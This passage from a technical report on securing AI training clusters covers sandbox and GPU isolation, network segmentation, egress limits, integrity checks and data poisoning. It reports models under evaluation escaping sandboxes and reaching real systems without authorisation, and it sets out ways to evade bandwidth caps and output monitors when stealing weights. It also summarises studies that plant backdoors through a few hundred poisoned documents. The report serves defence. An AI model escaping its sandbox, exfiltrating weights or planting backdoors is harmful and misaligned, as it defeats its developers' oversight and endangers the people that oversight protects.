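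The strongest arrangement is whole-device assignment, in which a virtual machine gets an entire GPU and runs the driver itself. A driver exploit then compromises the virtual machine's kernel instead of the host's. The host also has to use a hardware unit called an IOMMU to restrict which parts of its memory the GPU can access. Only one sandbox can use the GPU at a time. This matters little for the main training job, which usually needs every GPU in the machine, but it wastes GPU capacity when running thousands of small tests.

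Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory and computing units. DeepSeek uses MIG to time GPU programs written by models, because another job competing for the same units would distort the result. With time-sharing, several jobs take turns on the same units and share the same memory. The driver gives each job separate addresses, but one job can still fill the memory or cause a fault that stops the others. DeepSeek keeps a shared mode for tasks where speed does not affect the score. Time-sharing suits trusted jobs from one team but is a poor choice for jobs from different customers.

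In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let one program read data that another program on the same GPU had left in a small, fast memory. Nvidia's GPUs were not affected. Clearing that memory before another program can use it fixes the flaw. A cluster operator should likewise clear a GPU's main memory between jobs and check that the clearing works.

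The separation between programs can also fail in the memory chips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses its own memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring cells it has no permission to change. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed this on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, where it flipped eight bits. It flipped none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. In a training job, the neighbouring cells might contain weights, so an attacker could use this method to tamper with the model. Nvidia recommended switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors.

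The attack has since become much stronger. *GPUThor* (2026) reports 57,247 flipped bits on an A6000, where the older technique produced 22, and extends the attack to GPUs with ECC. Typical ECC corrects one wrong bit in a block of memory and detects two, so it is less dependable when flips are this common. The four GPUs tested were workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas large training clusters mostly use HBM, the type in the A100. A 2025 test found no flips on one A100, but this is only weak reassurance given how much the technique improved in a year. The dependable fix is to avoid putting users who distrust each other on the same GPU.

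Software that connects containers to GPUs has also had flaws that could let a container break out to the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which sets up a container's access to the GPU, needs high privileges on the host. In September 2024 Nvidia fixed a flaw reported by Wiz (CVE-2024-0132) that could let a malicious container image reach the host's files. The fix was incomplete, and a second one followed in February 2025 (CVE-2025-23359). In July 2025 Nvidia fixed another flaw found by Wiz (CVE-2025-23266), which could give a container control of the host. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit contains all three fixes. A virtual machine around each customer's containers would have kept an escape from reaching other customers.

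The simplest protection is to give a sandbox no GPU. Most coding tasks don't need a GPU, and Amazon and DeepSeek run most of their sandboxes on machines without accelerators.

### A layout for a reinforcement-learning run

Designers should assume that the model's code will sometimes take over its sandbox, and should keep anything worth stealing out of it. The following division draws on the Amazon and DeepSeek systems but is stricter than either in places.

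| Component | What it holds | What to keep out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer and model servers | Weights, optimizer state, storage credentials | Code written by the model |
| Agent worker | The exchange with the model; a token for one sandbox | Weights and storage credentials |
| Rollout sandbox | The task's files and tools | Credentials, answers and hidden tests |
| Grading sandbox | A clean copy of the task, the model's changes, the official tests | Credentials and anything else left from the rollout |

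A rollout then goes like this:

1. The agent worker asks the sandbox service for a sandbox built from the task's image.
2. The service starts one without credentials and blocks its outbound traffic, apart from any connections the task needs.
3. The worker passes the model's commands into the sandbox and returns the output to the model.
4. When the model finishes, the worker extracts its changes to the files and applies them in a fresh grading sandbox.
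5. The grading sandbox runs the tests, and the trainer receives a score.
6. The service destroys both sandboxes.

DeepSeek puts its GPU servers and its sandboxes on separate networks and allows traffic between them only through a single service. For its latest models, it has also moved the agent software off the GPU machines. It did this so that a rollout could survive when another job takes over the GPUs, but the move also reduces the amount of model-driven software running on the same machines as the weights.

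The trainer has to process whatever the sandbox sends back, so it should accept only plain text and numbers of limited size. Python's pickle format is a bad choice because loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it, which would let an attack reach the model's weights. Only the trusted side should open connections, so that the sandbox never needs permission to contact the trainer.

Such a layout can easily fail in practice. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues found in a live check that an unrelated program on the cluster could send commands to their sandboxes, and could have changed a grading sandbox's files and the model's reward. They now require a separate token for each sandbox. In another check, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software applied the rule. The service now rejects the label unless it can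 block outbound traffic. A diagram of the system would have shown neither fault, so it is worth trying to cross each boundary from inside a running sandbox.

Isolation can also change the scores. Of 500 reference solutions to coding tasks, 11 got a different verdict when outbound traffic was blocked, presumably because some tests need the network. A model trained under those conditions might get no reward for correct code. Before training starts, Amazon's team checks that the reference solution passes under the run's exact settings and that an empty solution fails. The team rejected two tasks because the empty solution passed.

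Destroying a sandbox is safer than cleaning it, because resetting the code repository doesn't remove installed packages, background processes or files stored outside it. Amazon allows limited reuse for grading after comparing the sandbox with a record of its original state, but this check covers only what the record includes. Destruction can also fail. In one stress test, 5,904 sandboxes kept running after the programs that had requested them gave up, and stopped only when the whole job ended. Leftover sandboxes waste memory and let any code still in them run longer.

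### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

The Stack reported that OpenAI models under evaluation left their sandbox in July 2026 through a shared internal service. So a company with a strong isolation layer can still be exposed through the services its sandboxes are allowed to use.

OpenAI described its response on 18 August. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended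 its monitoring. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written or otherwise untrusted code. The requirement also covers software that processes a model's output and could be compromised by it, such as a grader or a program that parses results. OpenAI did not say which isolation technology it chose, so it is unclear whether it adopted microVMs everywhere, as Bhardwaj had recommended seven weeks earlier.

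OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, closing routes between sandboxes and the rest of the network. It reduced standing privileges, or permanent permissions, so an intruder who takes over one of the remaining services gains less from it. It added network controls designed to keep a single compromised workload or service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks.

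OpenAI reported that these changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller runs. Many workloads involving Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, also remained paused until engineers could move them to environments that met the new standard. Safety and alignment work had priority for the move. The expanded monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covered.

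OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that the incident had made the work more urgent. At the time, it had not published a full technical account of what went wrong, and Forlini concluded that outsiders could not easily judge whether the changes were adequate.

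## Network isolation and limits on outbound data

Code that escapes a sandbox can attack only the machines it can reach over the network, which is why OpenAI tightened its network controls as well as its sandboxes in August 2026. Operators limit that reach by splitting the cluster's network into parts and allowing only the connections each part needs. They can also cap how fast data can leave, which makes very large files slow to steal.

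### Four networks in one cluster

Most large clusters have four networks. Each may have its own cables and switches, or configuration alone may keep them apart on shared hardware.

| Network | What it carries | Main way to divide it | Connections to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator fabric | Gradients and other exchanges between accelerators | A partition for each job or customer | Between hosts in the same job |
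| Storage | Datasets and checkpoints | Private endpoints that lead only to named buckets | From a job's hosts to that job's data |
| Management | Restarts, firmware updates, scheduler commands | Separate switches and isolated ports | Between management servers and the machines they control |
| User access | Logins, job submissions, results | A gateway that checks every login | From the gateway to the scheduler and notebooks |

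Under deny-by-default rules, a training host might be able to contact only the storage service, the key service, the scheduler and a log collector. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* points out that refusing all other outbound connections can stop an attack that has to download a second piece of malicious code, even if nobody has fixed the flaw that let the first piece in. Jobs still need software packages, so the operator has to keep an internal copy of the ones it allows. The rules should also cover domain name lookups, because a name server that forwards every query to the internet gives a thief a small outbound channel.

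One wrong setting can defeat network isolation and limits on outbound data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Private endpoints keep outsiders away from a bucket, but they can also let data leave. If an endpoint leads to the cloud provider's whole storage service, malicious code in a job can upload files to an attacker's bucket on the same provider without crossing the company's internet firewall. The operator can prevent this with an endpoint policy that lists the allowed buckets.

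On InfiniBand, a common type of accelerator network, a program called the subnet manager assigns hosts to partitions. The network card puts a partition number in each packet, and the receiving card drops packets from partitions it doesn't belong to. If 1,000 hosts share one partition, there are 999,000 possible pairs of sender and receiver. Splitting the hosts into ten partitions of 100 reduces that to 99,000. Partitions don't encrypt anything. Anyone who controls the subnet manager can move a host into any partition, so it needs as much protection as the rest of the management plane. Ethernet clusters can divide the fabric into virtual networks instead.

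It also matters where the rules run, because an intruder with administrator rights on a host can switch off a firewall in its operating system, and RDMA traffic bypasses that firewall anyway. A network card with its own processor, such as Nvidia's BlueField, can apply the rules outside the host's control, but only if the operator locks the card so that the host can't reconfigure it. Using these cards also gives the operator thousands more small computers to update.

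### Why one management machine can reach thousands

A cluster with 2,000 servers typically has 2,000 baseboard management controllers, the small processors that can restart a server or replace its firmware. Most of these controllers run the same firmware, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. If they share a password, an intruder needs to learn it only once. On an undivided network, somebody who controls one of them can try to log in to the other 1,999 directly. Many servers also let the operating system communicate with the server's controller, so an intruder may be able to get from a training job to the management network without passing through a firewall.

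The scheduler must be able to start jobs on every host, so each host has an agent, usually with administrator rights, that runs any job the scheduler sends. Slurm clusters commonly authenticate messages between hosts with a secret key stored on every host. An intruder with administrator rights on one host can read the key and may be able to forge requests from other users.

Operators can isolate the management network with separate switches and no route to the internet. They can also set the switches to forward a controller's traffic only to the management servers, so that a compromised controller can contact a few machines instead of 1,999. Administrators should enter through a gateway that requires a physical security key and records the session, preferably from a computer they don't use for email. Each controller should have its own password and accept only signed firmware. The operator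 should close the channel between the host and its controller if nothing needs it.

These measures help little if an intruder takes over a management server that controls the whole cluster. Four servers with separate credentials, each managing 500 machines, would limit the damage to a quarter of the cluster. Staged updates also limit damage. If operators install new firmware on 20 machines and wait a day before deciding whether to continue, a malicious version affects only 1% of the cluster in that time. These divisions slow engineers down during an outage, when they need to reach every machine quickly. Operators usually keep an emergency login for outages, and it needs at least as much protection as the normal one.

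### Using the size of the weights as a defence

In May 2025 Anthropic described "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. Most of its other new protections followed established practice, but it considered this one more experimental. A thief who wants the weights has to move a very large file, and the time this takes is

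time = size / rate

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1 TB. The table compares an ordinary fast connection with a limit of 1 MB/s, using the dataset and checkpoint sizes from the encryption examples. The 1 MB/s limit is an illustration, since Anthropic did not publish its own.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 Gb/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned text dataset | 60 TB | 13 hours | 1.9 years |
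| Full checkpoint with optimizer state | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 162 days |
| Weights alone | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 11.6 days |
| Archive of code | 10 MB | 8 milliseconds | 10 seconds |

The limit gives the defender time to notice the theft, so its value depends on how good the monitoring is. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give the thief's chance of finishing undetected as

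P(success) = (1 − p)ᵀ

where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days. If p is 5%, a thief who needs 11.6 days succeeds 55% of the time. Better monitoring that raises p to 20% reduces this to about 8%. Cutting the limit to 100 kB/s and leaving p at 5% reduces it to about 0.3%.

Anthropic hopes eventually to set its limits on outbound data so low that stealing the weights before anyone notices becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has compromised many of its systems. When a security system detects unusual use of bandwidth, it can block the traffic. The company also found that it had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why in order to set these limits, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. That may have been the larger benefit at first, since an operator can't set a low limit until it knows which transfers are legitimate.

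A training cluster should be able to tolerate a lower limit than servers that answer the public. But 1,000 hosts that each send 1 kB of logs per second to an outside monitoring service would use up a 1 MB/s limit, so the monitoring has to run inside the network. Finished models also have to leave eventually, and the operator can send them through a separate route that stays closed until several people approve a transfer.

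### How thieves could get around the limit

Compression is the most serious problem for this calculation. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. They started from 16 bits per weight, so the factor is 8 to 50 for weights already stored at one byte each. The theft that took 11.6 days then takes between 5.6 hours and 1.4 days. The lower factor has better support because it comes from a test of a restored model, though one with only 1.5 billion parameters. The case for the highest factors rests partly on how closely larger models' compressed weights match the originals. To make the theft take 11.6 days again, an operator would have to lower the limit from 1 MB/s to between 20 and 125 kB/s. Of the defences they tried, Brown and colleagues preferred a hidden watermark in the weights, which is inexpensive but only helps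 to trace a model after somebody has stolen it.

A limit on each server's outbound data does little against a thief who controls many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. Each server's share of a 1 TB model is 100 MB, which takes 100 seconds to send at 1 MB/s. The operator therefore has to cap total outbound data, including data sent to backups, log services and partners.

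A patient thief can stay under the cap, because sending 1 TB over a year takes only 32 kB/s. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a leak this slow may not matter, since the model could be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. This is reasonable if the thief wants to compete with the developer, but less reassuring if the model is dangerous in itself, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so a year later.

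Thieves can also hide weights inside legitimate traffic. If a server answers outside users, an attacker who controls it can choose words in its answers that encode pieces of the weights, then collect those answers through ordinary accounts. Rinberg and colleagues check for this by processing the same requests on a separate, trusted server and measuring how likely the model was to produce each word. On a 30-billion-parameter model, their method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the answers. For a 1 TB model that sends out 1,000 GB a day, they estimate that a theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief can compress the weights 50-fold, 200 days falls to four.

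Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether its production outputs come from a specific set of weights. For this project it began signing all its internal token traffic. The signing has caught one rare and harmless fault.

These checks suit a model's answers, which a second server can reproduce, but a cluster also sends out logs, measurements and files. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all of a cluster's traffic for later verification and process outgoing traffic to remove room for hidden data. So far this is a design with feasibility estimates. Such a recorder also holds copies of sensitive traffic, which may attract thieves. A simple limit on outbound data avoids that problem because it requires measuring only the amount and rate of communication. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*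 similarly distinguishes limits on links from devices that read the traffic.

Finally, someone can carry the weights out of the building. A pocket-sized drive holds 1 TB, and copying the weights to it at 1 GB/s takes 17 minutes. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that the thief can't do this. For that assumption to hold, the operator has to disable unused ports, keep an inventory of drives, destroy failed drives on site and prevent anyone from working on the machines alone.

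### Training methods are too small to protect this way

At a transfer limit that makes copying out the weights take 11.6 days, the 10 MB archive of code takes ten seconds. With a limit a hundred times lower, the code would still take only about 17 minutes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, have no natural "size defense". They also found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in most language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call.

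Some methods are much more complicated, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. These are harder for a person to remember but almost as easy to send, since 50,000 lines at 40 bytes each come to 2 MB.

RAND's main answer is to divide up the knowledge so that any one account, laptop or employee can expose only part of it. The report sets out five levels of protection for insights, matched to the same attackers as SL1 to SL5. The first consists mostly of ordinary precautions, and the table lists some of the measures the others add.

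| Level | How the organisation divides its methods | Some network and device rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Encrypted channels for sensitive work; managed phones |
| 3 | Named compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Divided networks; no personal devices or removable drives; controls on copying text and capturing screens |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, with boundaries that the operating system enforces | Air-gapped production networks; no wireless internet in secure facilities |
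| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Work only at approved secure sites, with no remote work |

An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network. For security level 3, RAND recommends segmenting traffic between machines inside the organisation, as well as traffic that enters or leaves it. This prevents a thief inside the cluster from collecting every team's code and sending it out in one archive.

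These restrictions make research harder, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas and can't easily do so without seeing one another's work. The report's level 5 measures include on-site living quarters and travel restrictions. The 20 specialists consulted for the report mostly agreed that strong protection requires strong measures and that these are expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. The levels are based largely on their judgement, and the complete packages of measures were not tested.

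Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which methods deserve protection and choose a higher level of protection for its weights than for its methods. Giving weights the higher level seems sensible for many developers. A bandwidth limit protects the weights without changing how most people work, whereas every extra compartment makes collaboration harder. Fewer thieves can also use a stolen method than stolen weights, because they need the means to train a model.

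### The SL5 draft standard

RAND's 2024 report outlined SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security engineers from AI laboratories, is trying to turn that outline into detailed requirements. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to let US laboratories reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the draft in March 2026 and updated it in June. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these can take years to prepare.

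The draft bans all connections between the SL5 network and outside networks. RAND's version made an exception for production use, but the draft's network supports only development, training and internal deployment. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that has almost automated AI research, and so gets more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them. A company that depends on customers would find the ban much harder to accept.

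Inside this network are weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. The work moves through the layers as follows:

1. Outside data arrives in a physically separate staging area and stays there until it passes screening.
2. Researchers develop code in the wider SL5 network. AI models can also run experiments there, on confined machines with few privileges.
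3. Code that needs direct access to the weights has to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters an enclave. Nobody may write code interactively inside one.
4. Results leave the enclave through hardware that caps the outbound rate.
5. Any transfer too large for the cap leaves on encrypted physical media.

The cap is in hardware so that it holds even if an attacker controls the enclave's software undetected. The draft doesn't set a figure, and a safe one may be uncomfortably low. Suppose an enclave holds 1 TB of weights and the developer wants a theft to take at least a year. The cap is then 32 kB/s, or roughly 8,000 tokens of text per second at four bytes each. If the developer assumes that a thief can compress the weights 50-fold, the cap drops to about 630 bytes per second. The enclave's entire output would then be limited to fewer than 160 tokens per second, which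 is very little for a laboratory that relies on AI systems to do research.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to stay within a low cap on outbound data. The laboratory can put systems that exchange a lot of data inside the enclave. It can remove a model's reasoning and send out only the answer, or send out only a plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside carry it out. They acknowledge that the approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that laboratories where this isn't true need other controls.

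### The conflict with training at several sites

Each enclave must be in a single facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. This rules out the usual way of training one model across several sites, which is to exchange gradients over fast links. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per number, one set of gradients is 2 TB. Sending it at 1 MB/s would take 23 days, and ordinary training may need a new set every few seconds.

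A courier delivering one 2 TB drive a day would move data at an average of 23 MB/s. But if each training step takes ten seconds, a site completes 8,640 steps between deliveries, and the copies of the model at different sites drift apart in the meantime. The draft offers, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which sites synchronise once a day by physical media. Reinforcement learning may cope with this delay better than other training because the sites can spend much of the day generating and scoring attempts, although they would be doing so with an increasingly outdated model.

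Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that training a frontier model across small groups of GPUs with slow, restricted connections would be at least 350 times less efficient than normal. The figure comes from Lucid's own modelling and assumes restrictions chosen to make such training impractical, so SL5 sites with thousands of accelerators each might do much better.

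Thiergart and colleagues present the conflict as an open question because they have doubts about encrypted long-distance links. If such a link can withstand attacks by the most capable states, there is much less reason to use couriers. If it can't, a developer may have to build one site large enough for the whole training run.

The draft also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to provide backups for encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail. Blocking is the safe response, but it lets one broken device cut off a site. A larger gap is the lack of measures specifically for AI models that try to steal their own weights or sabotage research, although according to the draft, defences against states should help.

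Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks, and called its bandwidth controls a step in that direction. In May 2026, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to find out how much productivity its main workflows would lose under extreme security, but its update that month gives no figure for the loss. It had not focused on the physical protection an isolated network would need. The company plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

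## Detecting tampering with data, code and training runs

Limits on outbound data don't stop sabotage. A job can detect tampering by checking that everything it loads exactly matches an approved version. These checks are reliable and need few resources, but they don't show whether the approved version was safe.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always returns 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known way to make two files with the same hash. A job can therefore check a downloaded file for tampering by hashing it and comparing the result with a hash recorded earlier.

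Comparing a file's hash with a recorded one won't reveal tampering if a saboteur can change both. Digital signatures solve this problem. Whoever approves the data signs the hash with a private key, and the training hosts check the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. Thousands of hosts can then verify a dataset while only one well-guarded service holds the private key. AES-GCM's tags don't allow this separation, because anyone who can check a tag can also create one.

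If the developer signed each file separately, a saboteur could still delete or swap files without being detected. A signed manifest reveals these changes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that lists every file's path and hash, with a signature covering the whole list. The job also has to check who signed the manifest, since a saboteur can sign an altered model with their own key. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the expected signer's identity as an input.

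Standard tools for detecting tampering are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a program that signs models of any size and format. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the program, has since turned its signature format into a standard. HiddenLayer, a security company that co-leads the project, says Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format. A proposal at the SciPy conference (2025) extended the method to datasets, so that one manifest could cover a model and its data.

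### Checking one shard with a Merkle tree

Suppose the developer stores the 60 TB of cleaned text in shards of 256 MB, which makes about 234,000 of them. A Merkle tree lets a job check any one shard without reading the other hashes. The developer builds it like this:

1. Hash every shard.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair: parent = SHA-256(left ‖ right).
3. Repeat with the results until only one hash, the root, is left. Each round halves the number, so this takes 18 rounds (2¹⁸ is 262,144).
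4. Sign the root.

To check a shard, the job hashes it and combines the result with the neighbouring hash from each of the 18 rounds in turn to compute a root. If this matches the signed root, the shard is unchanged. Besides the shard and the signed root, the job needs only 18 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes in total. An untrusted storage service can send these hashes with the shard, because false ones would lead to a different root. Practical designs mark shard hashes and pair hashes differently so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

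At this scale the tree doesn't save much. A plain list of the hashes would be about 7.5 MB, which every host could easily keep. The tree is more useful for checking single documents. If the dataset consists of 15 billion 4 kB documents, the list of hashes grows to 480 GB, while the proof for one document grows only to 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes. A tree also helps an engineer find where two copies of a dataset differ, by starting at the roots and following the branches that don't match.

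Hashing takes little time. If one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, the whole dataset takes about 17 core-hours, and a 14 TB checkpoint split evenly across 1,000 hosts takes 14 seconds using one core per host.

Checkpoints need more care than datasets because the job keeps producing new ones. An old checkpoint still has a valid signature, so a saboteur could put last week's copy in place of today's. To prevent this, the signed record should include the run's name, the training step, the code version, the dataset's root and the hash of the previous record, and a service outside the job has to store the latest step number. Signatures only detect changes made after signing, so they don't reveal whether malicious code inside the job altered the weights before submitting them.

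### Web data that changes after somebody lists it

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can tamper with a dataset that has no hashes. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes when the list is years old. If a site's domain name has since expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

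In 2023, controlling 0.01% of the images in the image datasets LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost no more than $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains that had hosted images for each of the ten datasets they studied. They served no images from these domains, but counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

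If the list contains a hash of each original image, the downloader can reject any image that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes. Checking the hashes stops the attack completely but wastes a lot of data, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A developer can avoid this loss by keeping its own copy from the start, if it can afford the storage and has the right to keep the images.

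Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but nearly all the unofficial download programs didn't check them.

A hash also can't detect tampering that happened before the data was hashed. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this with Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. Someone could vandalise an article shortly before it was copied. Editors would soon repair the live page, but the published copy would keep the malicious version and have a valid hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, ignoring obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit. They recommended holding each copy back for a day and applying any repairs made by trusted editors. For English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of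 malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

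The documents were meant to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger was a fixed phrase, and the intended behaviour was to produce gibberish. The team measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, on 300 prompts with and without the phrase, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

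The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and for fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests.

Random inspection would almost certainly miss a small number of poisoned documents in a large dataset. If 250 of 15 billion are poisoned and reviewers read a million at random, they have less than a 2% chance of seeing even one.

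The main result covers only gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they tested a backdoor that made the model switch to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened it. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

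Later work supports the general concern more than the specific number. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a much more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs a program from an attacker's server. They poisoned only the initial web text, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger word that could easily occur in a user's own file paths, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure fell to 10.5%.

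At that rate the text contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Harder behaviours therefore seem to need many more documents. But the attack worked better on larger models, and standard benchmarks did not reveal it. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with the poison and 58.3% without it.

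An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing enough of them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. They inserted the comments into stored copies of pages, to avoid affecting real sites:

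P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is possible with automated commenting. Filters therefore reduce the risk, but not enough to be relied on. Some developers rewrite text with a language model to improve its quality. This removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

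Graf and colleagues also found that larger models retained less of the poison after clean fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite. But Graf's team used smaller models and tested a general preference for one company over another rather than a triggered command. Neither study shows what would happen in a frontier model.

### Why checking a dataset on its own can miss the poison

A developer might test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it and looking for strange behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this test can give false reassurance. They told a model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael, and trained a second copy of the model on the lists. The lists contained no German, and the second model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written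 for other users to the training data, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every training example includes the name, the data don't show whether the odd behaviour goes with the name or the task, and training tends to link it to the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name leads the model to link the behaviour to the name instead. They saw a similar effect with examples of cheating on tests, where mixing in clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under the prompt used with those examples from 6.7% to 15.7%.

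A developer should test the mixture it will actually use, including any clean data that resembles the suspicious part. It should also record where and when it got each document. Signatures can't keep poisoned data out, but if a source later turns out to be malicious, signed manifests show which runs used it, so the developer knows which models to retrain.

### The LiteLLM compromise and the software chain

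In March 2026 attackers reached AI companies through a chain of trusted software. The most important target for these companies was LiteLLM, a widely used Python library that connects applications to language models. Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner for software, on 19 March, according to Datadog's timeline in TechInformed. On 24 March malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Coopersmith (2026) warned about versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 that day in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* and linked them to the Trivy compromise.

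Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of litellm both contained code that stole credentials. In 1.82.7, the code ran when a program loaded the affected part of the library, but in 1.82.8, installing the package was enough to trigger it (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). PyPI blocked the package within hours.

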